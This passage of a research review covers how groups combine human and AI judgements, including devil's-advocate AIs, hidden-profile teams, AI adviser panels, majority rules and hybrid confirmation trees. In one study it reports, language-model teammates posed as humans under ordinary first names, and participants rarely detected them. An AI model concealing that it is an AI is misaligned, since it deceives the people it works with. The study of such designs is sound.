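Satisfaction rose significantly for both juniors and seniors, but neither group's psychological safety did. The juniors still felt much less safe than the seniors. One junior said the bot had made them feel less alone in disagreeing, while a senior said they had increasingly ignored it.

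There were only 12 juniors. Each group also met twice, so if the bot came second, practice could explain part of the improvement. More importantly, the choices had no right answer, and the groups could have become happier with their decisions without making better ones. In the devil's advocate experiment, the most accurate groups were the least satisfied.

### Supportive and contrarian teammates

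In both of those experiments, people knew that the critic was a machine. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) hid this. They placed 905 people in groups of three, and in some groups one or two members were language models with ordinary first names. Some models had a supportive persona and praised contributions and looked for agreement, while others had a contrarian persona and questioned assumptions and raised alternatives.

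Each person did a task alone, discussed it with teammates by text for ten minutes, and then did it again alone. The task was to rank items for surviving a crash in the snow, to judge a dilemma about a self-driving car, or to invent a film plot. Participants could hardly tell AI teammates from human ones. They recognised 31 percent of the AI teammates as AI and mistook 28 percent of the human ones for AI.

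In groups of two people and one AI, a contrarian AI lowered psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. It also lowered discussion quality by 0.86 standard deviations, as rated by people who didn't know which groups contained an AI. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 and had no clear effect on safety. The quality score partly measured how well members engaged with one another and combined their ideas, so a member who keeps objecting will tend to lower it even if the objections are good.

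The contrarian AI's objections may well have been good. On the survival task, the only one with an expert answer, people who had discussed it with one contrarian AI improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. But people whose teammates were two supportive AIs also improved more, by 0.62, so disagreement can't fully explain the gains. The exercise is well known, and the language models may have had some information about the answer. On the other two tasks, neither persona significantly affected how much people improved.

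### An AI that holds some of the facts

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to study whether groups share what they know. Members can see which option is best only if they combine facts that each of them alone knows. Suppose Marta, Ivo and Dan are hiring a colleague, and every fact about the candidates, Lena and Tom, counts equally.

| | Lena | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows | 2 weaknesses | 2 strengths |
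| Only Marta knows | 1 strength | 1 weakness |
| Only Ivo knows | 1 strength | 1 weakness |
| Only Dan knows | 1 strength | 1 weakness |
| All the facts together | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

Each of the three doctors knows one strength and two weaknesses of Lena's, and two strengths and one weakness of Tom's. All of them therefore prefer Tom, and he would win however their votes were counted, although Lena is the better candidate. If only Marta and Ivo share what they know, the candidates are tied. Lena is ahead only if Dan also shares what he knows.

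If Dan is replaced by an AI with exactly the information he had, it will recommend Tom. The other two should ignore this recommendation but use the AI's facts, which they need. Measures of reliance that count only whether a group follows or rejects a recommendation don't capture whether it uses the facts.

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, ran an experiment with 215 students in 81 teams. Each team had to choose a pilot from four candidates, with ten facts about each. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Everyone on the team knew Gamma's bad points and the other candidates' good ones, but most of Gamma's good points were split among its members.

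Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a GPT-3.5 chatbot with all 40 facts. In the rest, two people worked with a chatbot that had the third person's facts. Nobody told the teams how many of the facts the chatbot had.

| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with one person's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Facts known to everyone that people mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
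| Facts known to one member that people mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 28% | 68% | 29% |

The fully informed AI more than doubled the teams' accuracy, but it did not have to collaborate with anyone to find the answer. Zercher and colleagues had given it every fact, told it how to weigh them, and checked that it recommended Gamma. The teams would have done best to always follow it, so those that chose someone else relied on it too little, though they could not have known that beforehand.

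The partly informed AI is more like a real colleague. It got people to mention far more of the scattered facts, but its teams were no more accurate than teams without AI, and barely better than guessing. Zercher and colleagues think mistrust was the main reason. People rated this AI as less trustworthy than the fully informed one (3.21 against 3.47 out of 5) and questioned its statements more, perhaps because no human member could confirm the facts only it had.

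The partly informed AI also created a new imbalance. Teams discussed its unique facts almost three times as intensively as those of one human member and almost twice as intensively as those of the other, although only the larger difference was clearly more than chance. While members checked what the AI had told them, they paid less attention to what their human partner knew.

Mistrust may not be needed to explain the poor results, however. The partly informed AI always recommended a wrong candidate, so the teams that rejected its recommendation were right to do so. They may simply have had too few facts in front of them. Suppose a team considers every fact that all its members know and a share *f* of the scattered ones. Gamma's good points then outnumber the bad ones by 1 + 6*f* − 3, and each rival's do so by 4 − 6*f*. Gamma's lead is the difference:

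12*f* − 6

Based on the shares of scattered facts that people mentioned, Gamma would trail by 1.3 points in the teams without AI and lead by 3.4 points in the teams with the fully informed AI. With the partly informed AI, it would lead by only 0.9 points, and a team that forgot or doubted a single fact could easily miss the difference. These averages don't capture variation between teams, but they show that a team can share much more information and still not share enough.

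The published test statistics imply that 11 of the 28 teams with the partly informed AI included someone who had preferred Gamma before the discussion, and that eight of those 11 chose Gamma, while none of the other 17 did. So the AI's facts never led a team to Gamma unless one of its human members already favoured it.

Outside the laboratory, what an AI knows may never come up unless someone thinks to ask. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026) proposes using AI as an institutional memory that recalls a team's past decisions and the lessons from them. But people who work with AI tend to fall back on brief exchanges about the task, according to *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (2026).

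In an earlier study, *Human-AI teaming* (2023), Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues filmed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses, in 45 teams of four, treating a simulated patient. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient and shows its data on a screen. It couldn't speak, so people had to consult it. The more successful half of the teams consulted it about as often as the rest did, but apparently made better use of the information. After consulting it, their members suggested new diagnoses and voiced doubts more often than chance would predict. In the less successful half, these links were too weak to distinguish from chance.

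Bienefeld and colleagues expected people to speak up more easily with information from a machine because they would be less afraid of embarrassment. Their results fit that idea but are weak evidence for it. For new diagnoses, the link had a z-score of 3.01 in the better teams and 1.55 in the others, and the difference between those scores could be due to chance. Skilled teams may also have been better at both reading the ventilator and treating the patient, without one causing the other.

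### A seat and a vote

*Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023), an early study of 20 English teachers in China, made an AI a member of the group in the most literal way, by letting it vote. Two teachers and an AI each presented a ranking of three student essays, then held a 15-minute discussion and a majority vote. A neural network produced the AI's scores and explanations, while a hidden researcher, following fixed rules, controlled when the AI asked or answered questions.

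The teachers thought the AI could make the rankings fairer and more objective, but they treated it as a secondary member. It could explain its scores but could not take in or build on what they said. In pilot tests, it had stated its conclusions so firmly that they sounded like the official answer, so Zheng and colleagues made it sound less certain when its model was less certain. The AI was inflexible partly because of when the study was done. Two years later, Yan and colleagues found that people could rarely identify an AI teammate in a text chat.

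The vote gave the AI more power than its place in the conversation suggests. If the two teachers on the committee each independently pick the better of two essays 70 percent of the time, they will disagree in 42 percent of cases, and the AI will decide all of those. The group can therefore rely on the AI without any member doing so, as in the case of the secretary who added the AI's vote to the doctors' votes.

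### When the dissenting AI is wrong

A group may not benefit from resisting its first impression, since that impression may have been right. To detect over-reliance, an experiment needs cases where the right answer is known and the AI is sometimes wrong. Only two of these six studies compared groups' decisions with wrong AI advice.

| Study | Could it detect over-reliance on the AI? |
|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Yes, on RiskComp |
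| Zercher and colleagues | Yes, in teams whose AI recommended the wrong pilot |
| Yan and colleagues | No, they did not compare people's answers with what the AI had argued for |
| Lee and colleagues | No, the choices had no right answer |
| Bienefeld and colleagues | No, they did not test how teams handled wrong information from the ventilator |
| Zheng and colleagues | No, they studied how teachers worked with the AI, not whether the rankings were right |

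Even the devil's advocate experiment measured reliance on RiskComp, not on the language model that played the devil's advocate. If the language model talked a group out of a correct RiskComp recommendation, the group would seem to rely too little on AI, when in fact it had wrongly trusted the language model over RiskComp.

This could happen often, because a devil's advocate objects whether or not the others are right. RiskComp was right on about 56 percent of the test cases, so its critic argued for the wrong answer more often than for the right one. If the critic had been equally likely to talk groups out of right and wrong recommendations, it would have made them less accurate. It can help only if its true objections persuade people more than its false ones.

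A devil's advocate has to overturn wrong decisions at a higher rate than right ones, and how much higher depends on how accurate the group already is. The five doctors who used an AI to settle their three-to-two splits were right in 881 of 1,000 cases and wrong in 119. Suppose a devil's advocate reverses 20 percent of their wrong decisions and only 5 percent of their right ones. It corrects about 24 mistakes but causes 44 new ones. To reduce the total number of mistakes, it would have to be more than seven times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. That is plausible for a maths puzzle, where the group can check a good objection, but much less so for judging a mole from a photograph.

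Some evidence suggests that groups follow an AI even when it's wrong. Zheng and colleagues cite an older experiment by Foster and Coovert, in which a simulated agent's recommendations significantly influenced groups of students whether or not they were true. The newer results are more reassuring. None of the devil's advocates significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was right. In the pilot task, three of the 11 teams with a partly informed AI and an early supporter of Gamma ended up choosing someone else, compared with five of 11 such teams without AI. That comparison favors the AI, though, because one supporter is half of a two-person team but only a third of a three-person team.

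GPT-3.5 also argued clumsily. A model that argues better could correct more wrong decisions, but it could also turn more right decisions into wrong ones, and a small change in accuracy might hide many changes of both kinds. Chiang and colleagues recorded everyone's private prediction before each discussion, which a researcher would need to count the two kinds separately, but their main comparisons do not separate them.

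## Advice from several AI systems

Groups in the devil's advocate experiment had two AI advisers, RiskComp and a language model that argued against RiskComp's recommendations. Anyone can now collect several AI opinions by asking different chatbots the same question or asking one chatbot repeatedly. The advisers then form a crowd, and people have to decide how much weight to give their agreement or disagreement. Condorcet's jury theorem supports asking more advisers only if their errors are independent.

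### One, three or five advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested panels of AI advisers on 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person worked alone, so the panel was the only group. Each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. They gave an answer, saw the advice of one, three or five AIs in turn, and answered again.

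The AIs were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the case. Tsuchiya and Baba used only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 percent. A language model turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation. Before seeing any advice, people were right about 64 percent of the time.

With three AIs, people got 73.7 percent of the income predictions right, compared with 70.6 percent with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was about 68 percent with three AIs and 64 percent with one. Five AIs gave no further benefit on either task. On the reoffending task, panel size made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.104), although people matched the majority more often with five AIs than with one (85 versus 80 percent). Each condition had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of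 the larger panel.

Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that disagreement among five advisers overloaded people. It is also possible that the fourth and fifth trees had little to add. When three equally accurate advisers agree, following their majority is the same as following any one of them. When they split two to one and the majority is right, an adviser picked at random would be right only two-thirds of the time, so the majority does better by a third. When the majority is wrong, it does worse by a third. Therefore:

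majority's accuracy = one adviser's accuracy + (share of cases with two right − share with one right) ÷ 3

If three independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, exactly two are right in 44.1 percent of cases and exactly one is right in 18.9 percent. Their majority vote is therefore right 70 + (44.1 − 18.9) ÷ 3 = 78.4 percent of the time. All of the improvement comes from cases where the advisers disagree, so a panel that never disagrees is no more accurate than one adviser.

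The trees agreed more often than independent advisers would. The published averages imply that three trees were unanimous in roughly two-thirds of the income cases and just over half of the dating cases. Independent advisers of the same accuracy would be unanimous in 37 percent of cases. Some of the extra agreement probably came from easy cases, but the trees had also learned from the same 500 examples.

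### Unanimous and divided panels

People usually gave up a right answer when all three AIs contradicted it, keeping it only 21 percent of the time on questions about income, 42 percent on reoffending and 32 percent on dating. When one of the three AIs agreed with them, they kept it 60, 75 and 65 percent of the time.

A dissenting AI also made people less willing to accept good advice. On income, they corrected 90 percent of their wrong answers when all three AIs gave the right one, but only 46 percent when two did. Tsuchiya and Baba say that unanimity encourages over-reliance and that a lone dissent relieves the pressure to conform. But the AIs were more accurate when they agreed, so people had good reason to follow them more.

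With five AIs, people became more accurate after a four-to-one vote in all three tasks. After a three-to-two vote, their accuracy did not change significantly in any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, and people did become less confident after such votes on income and reoffending. However, people rated the AI support as about equally confusing whatever the panel size (on income, 2.40, 2.41 and 2.43 out of 6). We would also expect people to become less confident if they understood that a three-to-two vote is weak evidence.

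In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave a panel of three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone, and tested it with 88 new people. Neither accuracy nor any measure of reliance differed significantly from the results with the plain panel. People making dating predictions thought the human-like panel could save them more effort, and those predicting income felt more in control of their decisions. But these were the only two significant differences in 30 comparisons (ten questions in each of three tasks), about as many as chance would produce.

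### Why larger panels look more divided

Even ideal advisers will often disagree. Sasahara and colleagues imagine *K* independent advisers choosing between two options, each with the same probability *p* > 1/2 of being right. They compare the chance that the majority is right, with ties settled by a coin toss, with the chance of a visible split, meaning at least two advisers on each side. A lone dissenter doesn't count as a visible split because that adviser could have made a mistake.

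If six advisers are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance that exactly four are right is 15 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4² = 0.311, where 15 is the number of ways to choose four of the six. The chances for other numbers of right advisers are calculated the same way.

| Advisers who are right | Chance | Vote the user sees | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 6–0 | Wrong |
| 1 | 3.7% | 5–1 | Wrong |
| 2 | 13.8% | 4–2 | Wrong |
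| 3 | 27.6% | 3–3 | Coin toss |
| 4 | 31.1% | 4–2 | Right |
| 5 | 18.7% | 5–1 | Right |
| 6 | 4.7% | 6–0 | Right |

With six advisers, the majority is right 68 percent of the time, counting half of the ties as right. The panel is visibly split in the three middle rows, which add up to 73 percent. With five advisers, the majority would also be right 68 percent of the time, but the panel would be visibly split only 58 percent of the time. The sixth adviser therefore makes the panel look divided more often without making its majority more accurate.

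For any panel of four or more, the chance of a visible split is one minus the chance that none, one, all or all but one of the advisers are right. With *q* = 1 − *p*, that is:

P(visible split) = 1 − *q*ᴷ⁻¹(*Kp* + *q*) − *p*ᴷ⁻¹(*Kq* + *p*)

If advisers are usually right and err independently, adding more of them makes it almost certain that the majority will be right, but also that at least one will disagree. With 20 advisers who are each 90 percent accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, but the user sees a split about 88 percent of the time.

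As a panel of advisers grows, a visible split and a correct majority both approach certainty, and the advisers' accuracy determines which does so faster. Suppose each adviser is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*. A large panel avoids a visible split mainly when all the advisers, or all but one, are right, and each new adviser multiplies the chance of this by about *p*. Each new adviser also multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by about √(4*pq*). The two factors are equal when *p*² = 4*pq*, which gives *p* = 0.8, so a correct majority approaches certainty faster only when *p* is above 0.8.

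When advisers' accuracy is below 0.8, adding more of them eventually makes a visible split at least as likely as a right majority. This first happens with 6 advisers at an accuracy of 0.6, with 14 at 0.7 and with 32 at 0.75. It never happens at 0.8 or above.

Most splits have a right majority. With 14 advisers who are each 70 percent accurate, a visible split and a right majority occur together 89 percent of the time. Adding advisers can still improve the majority after the crossing, and Sasahara and colleagues propose the crossing only as a reference point for experiments on how to present advice. Even for that purpose, a panel's average accuracy can mislead. If the advisers are 51 percent accurate on half the questions and 89 percent accurate on the rest, they average 70 percent, but a panel of 14 still has a right majority slightly more often than a visible split (76 against 73 percent).

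### How far to trust a narrow majority

If the advisers are independent and equally accurate, the chance that their majority is right depends only on how many votes it leads by. For a lead of *d* votes, it is:

1 ÷ (1 + (*q*/*p*)ᵈ)

If 14 advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, the chance that their majority will be right is 93.8 percent before they vote. If they then split eight to six, the chance that the majority is right falls to 84.5 percent, the same as when two advisers agree. Someone who trusts the panel less after seeing that split has understood the evidence, even if the majority turns out to be right.

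By the same formula, a two-to-one or three-to-two majority deserves as much trust as a single adviser, and a four-to-one majority as much as three advisers who agree. People in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment did not treat these as equivalent. This table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer when they disagreed with it.

| Vote among the AIs | Lead | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
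|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

In every task, when the majority's lead was the same, people switched less if there were more dissenters. They may have paid too much attention to the dissenters and too little to the lead. But switching less may also have been reasonable, because the AIs probably split more often on difficult cases, where their majority deserved less trust, and because the trees weren't independent.

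Sasahara and colleagues expect that people who see more splits among advisers will be at least as likely to doubt a correct majority. They also expect that reconciling the opinions will take no less mental effort as the minority grows. Both are hypotheses that nobody has tested yet. A test would have to vary both the number of advisers and their accuracy, whereas Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were all 70 percent accurate and their largest panel had only five members.

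### When agreement is weak evidence

When three independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, their unanimous answers are right 93 percent of the time. Suppose instead that they give one shared answer in a random half of cases, also right 70 percent of the time, and judge independently in the rest. They will all agree in about 68 percent of cases, but they will be right in only 76 percent of those.

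Sasahara and colleagues simulated a larger panel of 14 advisers, each 70 percent accurate, to see how shared errors affect it. When the advisers were independent, they were all wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 in the scores that determined whether each adviser was right, they were all wrong on about one question in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, on one in 66. The advisers visibly split on 95 percent of questions when independent, 82.5 percent at a correlation of 0.2, and 63 percent at 0.5. Higher correlation therefore made the panel look more united while making its unanimous verdicts less reliable. Real panels can also be highly correlated. In an audit that Sasahara and colleagues cite, nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

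Correlated errors don't always make the majority less accurate. In another of their examples, all three advisers are right in 50 percent of cases, two are right in 30 percent, and none is right in the remaining 20 percent. Each adviser is right 70 percent of the time. Although their errors are correlated, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, slightly more often than if the errors were independent, because it is right whenever the advisers disagree. When they all agree, they are right only 71 percent of the time, so a user should trust the majority more when the advisers are divided.

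### Quiz teams with two AI helpers

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied teams that had more than one AI helper. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI helpers at a time from a pool of 16. The helpers ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the team questions, the players agreed on a first answer, saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

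The players' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent for an AI picked at random and 81.7 percent for the final answers. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to follow would have scored 77.6 percent, so the teams achieved complementarity. One likely reason is that quiz players can often recognise an answer they couldn't recall. The extra time to think after their first answer may also have helped, and no teams answered twice without AI for comparison.

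Teams missed help in 3.9 percent of the cases where they started wrong and an AI had the right answer. They were misled in 1.7 percent of the cases where they started right. The first rate is low partly because a team counted as missing help only if it kept its first answer, so switching to the other AI's wrong answer did not count. The second is low partly because at least one AI supported the team's right answer in 604 of the 666 cases where it could have been misled. The errors were concentrated in a few situations.

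| Team's first answer | What the AIs did | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Agreed with each other | Kept the wrong answer | 0.7% of 417 |
| Wrong | Disagreed with each other | Kept the wrong answer | 6.2% of 581 |
| Wrong | One repeated the team's answer, the other was right | Kept the wrong answer | 64.5% of 31 |
| Right | Neither supported the team | Gave up the right answer | 12.9% of 62 |

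About half of the missed help came from the 31 cases in the third row. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but keeping their answer may have been a sensible policy for the teams. The paper's figures imply at least 183 cases in which a team and one AI agreed on the right answer while the other AI contradicted them. So when a team and one AI disagreed with the other AI and one side was right, the team's side was right at least 85 percent of the time. This estimate is rough, because the cases in which teams started right and those in which they started wrong add up to more than the 1,440 decisions reported.

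The results are less clear for cases where both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Gor and colleagues write that teams then gave up right answers more than 10 percent of the time. But their detailed breakdown shows no such errors when the AIs agreed, and the 12.9 percent in it is for cases where neither AI supported the team. They also report that teams that switched to an answer both AIs agreed on were right every time. That figure excludes questions that the team and both AIs got wrong, so it can't show how often the AIs misled a team that didn't already have the right answer.

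Agreement between AIs is also stronger evidence that they are right in a quiz than in a yes-or-no prediction. Two AIs that independently get a quiz question wrong will usually give different answers, but two that misjudge whether a mole is cancerous must agree, because there is only one wrong answer.

On other questions, an AI could answer for the team without asking, unless the team had muted it. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. However, 73 percent of the decisions to mute an AI came later than they should have, sometimes after it had lost the team points.

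### A second opinion from a person

An earlier study, *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), tested whether a second opinion from a person helps people use AI advice. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw the judgement of another worker, whom the researchers had chosen for agreeing with the AI often (77 percent of the time), half the time or seldom (30 percent).

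In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions made people less likely to accept wrong advice but also more likely to reject correct advice, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The second experiment, with 516 people, presented the same opinions as coming either from a person or from another AI. This label had no significant effect on how people used the advice, so the results probably also apply when the second opinion comes from an AI.

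Some of the second opinions were too poor to help. A worker who agreed with the AI on only six of the 20 reviews could have been right on at most 11 (those six and the five the AI got wrong). People would have done well to ignore such an adviser, but they followed the AI less when the worker contradicted it, whether the AI was right or wrong. They did not follow it more when the worker agreed.

In the third experiment, 336 people saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Overall, this produced the same trade-off. But people who asked at least once and whose adviser usually agreed with the AI accepted wrong advice less often, without a matching increase in how often they rejected right advice. This is promising, although people who ask for another opinion may differ from those who don't, and Lu and colleagues did not find the same benefit with advisers who seldom agreed with the AI.

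### What to show the group

Suppose Marta, Ivo and Dan's hospital buys three AI systems, each of which correctly classifies 70 percent of melanomas and 70 percent of harmless moles. As in the earlier example, half the moles are melanomas, and the doctors should order a biopsy whenever the odds of melanoma exceed 1 to 12. For one mole, they see only the majority result, which is "harmless".

If the three AIs are independent, and two say "harmless" while one says "melanoma", the odds of melanoma are 3 to 7, and the patient needs a biopsy. If all three say "harmless", the odds are about 1 to 12.7, just low enough to send the patient home. The doctors therefore need to see the vote count. Sasahara and colleagues similarly recommend that a system keep a minority's warning of a serious risk visible even when it presents one combined answer.

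But the vote isn't enough either. If the three AIs share an answer half the time, as in the example above, a unanimous "harmless" leaves the odds of melanoma at about 1 to 3, and the patient needs a biopsy after all. The doctors would see the same three votes in both cases. Confidence scores may not help them much. Quiz teams that used the AIs' stated confidence to choose between conflicting answers were right only 54.5 percent of the time, though few teams did this.

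The most useful addition would be a record of how often each kind of vote was right on past moles. The hospital could measure this without assuming that the AIs are independent or knowing why they agree. The hospital would need enough moles with a confirmed diagnosis, and would have to start again whenever a supplier replaced its model. A system could also compare the AIs' rate of split votes with the rate expected from independent advisers, as Sasahara and colleagues propose, but easy cases can make independent advisers look as if they share errors.

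Such a record would also help a panel decide how to count the AIs' votes. Suppose five doctors, each right 70 percent of the time, give each of the three AIs a vote. If the AIs all side with one doctor against the other four, the vote is tied at four to four. But if the record shows that unanimous AI verdicts are right only 76 percent of the time, the three AIs together should count as about 1.4 doctors, so they should not cancel out the doctors' four-to-one majority.

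## Separate judgements combined by a rule

A hospital can use a rule to combine diagnoses from its doctors and AI systems. The doctors can then diagnose a mole without seeing the AI's answer, so they don't have to decide how much weight to give it. One simple rule is the hybrid confirmation tree. A doctor and an AI diagnose the mole separately, and if they agree, that is the diagnosis. If they disagree, a second doctor also diagnoses it, and the second doctor's answer is final.

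### A majority of three

Whichever answer Ivo gives, either Marta or the AI has already given it. The tree therefore always produces the same result as a majority vote among Marta, Ivo and the AI, but it saves Ivo the work when his vote couldn't change anything. Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. Marta and Ivo are both right in *p*² of cases. In another 2*p*(1 − *p*) they would disagree, and the AI's vote decides:

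accuracy of the tree = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*m*

If the AI is exactly as accurate as the people, this becomes 3*p*² − 2*p*³, the accuracy of a majority of three equal voters in Condorcet's theorem. When each is 70 percent accurate, the group is 78.4 percent accurate, the same as the three AI advisers earlier. If the AI's accuracy is 80 percent and the people's stays at 70, the group's rises to 82.6 percent.

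The tree also requires fewer human judgements than a majority vote of three doctors. Marta and the 80 percent AI disagree in 38 percent of cases, so the hospital needs an average of 1.38 human judgements per mole. The majority vote needs 2.42, even if the third doctor judges only when the first two disagree.

Marta and Ivo can overrule the AI only if they both disagree with it. Two independent people who are each right 70 percent of the time are right 84.5 percent of the time when they agree. If the AI is more accurate than that, the hospital would make fewer mistakes by always following it.

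In practice the limit is often lower. *The hybrid confirmation tree* applies the rule to six sets of recorded judgements about skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and rearrests. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people, and it used 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than majorities of 15 people. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six sets. In five of them, people's answers were more similar to one another's than to the AI's. When two people tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence against the AI than the formula assumes.

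The hospital can also adjust how often the tree makes each kind of mistake. Most AI systems give a probability, and the hospital chooses how high it must be to count as a vote for melanoma. Suppose the hospital lowers this threshold until the 80 percent AI catches 95 percent of melanomas but clears only half of the harmless moles. With two 70 percent doctors, the tree then misses 11 of every 100 melanomas instead of 17, and leads to biopsies for 30 of every 100 harmless moles instead of 17. This is worthwhile if a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, as in the earlier examples.

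### Recorded decisions with and without advice

Most hospitals that use AI have it advise a doctor, so the more practical question is whether the tree does better than advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The people included dermatologists judging skin lesions, endoscopists judging colonoscopy videos, and members of the public judging reviews, headlines, deepfakes and the chance of rearrest. Each dataset had some judgements that people made alone and some that people made with AI advice.

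For each case, Berger and colleagues took the AI's answer, paired up the people who had judged alone, and worked out what the tree would have decided. They compared these simulated decisions with the real decisions of people who had received advice. The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Overall, it was 4.45 points more accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 3.73 to 5.27. In four datasets, the interval for that dataset alone included zero.

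The difference arose in the third or so of cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| When the AI contradicted the first person | Advised person | Tiebreaker in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: sided with it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. The tiebreakers had no first answer to defend and didn't know what the AI had answered, so they judged only the case. They agreed with more of the AI's mistakes than advised people did, but the AI was right 77 percent of the time, so the tree gained more correct answers than it lost.

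In four of the datasets, different people judged with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people accepted advice by comparing the two groups. They counted acceptance as zero on any case where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI. This probably understates somewhat how often people accepted advice, but it doesn't affect the comparison of accuracy, which uses the final answers.

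### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Let *H* be the share of right opposing advice that people accept, and *F* the share of wrong opposing advice they accept. *H* corresponds to the RAIR, and 1 − *F* to the RSR. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, then:

accuracy with advice = *pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*mH*

The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. Written in the same way, the tree's formula is:

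accuracy of the tree = *pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*mp*

If the person is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the measured rates of 34 and 80 percent give an accuracy with advice of 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.34 = 0.754. The tree's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.826, about 7 points higher.

That lead is too large, because the formula assumes that the tiebreaker is right 70 percent of the time whether or not the AI is. The real tiebreakers were right 71 percent of the time when the AI was right and only 47 percent when it was wrong, presumably because some cases are hard for both people and the AI. Judging separately therefore didn't make their errors independent of the AI's. With the measured rates, the tree is right 79.6 percent of the time and its lead shrinks to 4.3 points, close to what Berger and colleagues found.

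This table gives the results for 1,000 cases, starting from the AI's 800 right answers.

| Procedure | AI mistakes corrected | Right AI answers overruled | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| One person with advice | 112 | 158 | 754 |
| Tree, with the measured tiebreaker rates | 66 | 70 | 796 |
| Tree, if all errors were independent | 98 | 72 | 826 |

The tree does better than advice mainly because it overrules fewer right answers, although it also corrects fewer wrong ones. With realistic tiebreakers, it does about as well as always following the AI.

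The same is true of the averages in Berger and colleagues' data. Out of every 100 cases, the AI on average contradicted the first person correctly in 21 and incorrectly in 13. Always following the AI would get 21 of those 34 cases right, and so would the tree (0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13 ≈ 21). So in the average dataset, the second person was right to overrule the AI about as often as they were wrong to. A hospital that must have a human approve every decision can use the tree while losing almost no accuracy, but it shouldn't expect the tree to outperform a good AI by much.

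The tree's advantage also depends on how often the AI is right. The tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those gaps stayed the same, the tree would be less accurate overall than people with advice if the AI were right less than about 53 percent of the time.

### When advice does better

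An advised person can fall short by failing to tell right advice from wrong, or by being too reluctant to accept any advice. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is right advice:

- discrimination: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- reluctance: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A *d*′ of zero means that people accept wrong advice as often as right advice, and a positive *c* means that they tend to reject both kinds. The overall rates of 34 and 20 percent have *z*-values of −0.41 and −0.84. This gives a *d*′ of 0.43 and a *c* of 0.63, which means that people could barely distinguish good advice from bad and were reluctant to accept either.

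People given advice would do as well as the tree if they discriminated better between right and wrong advice. In the example above, a person who still rejected 80 percent of wrong advice would match the tree's 79.6 percent by accepting 52 percent of right advice instead of 34 percent. That requires a *d*′ of about 0.9, twice the actual figure.

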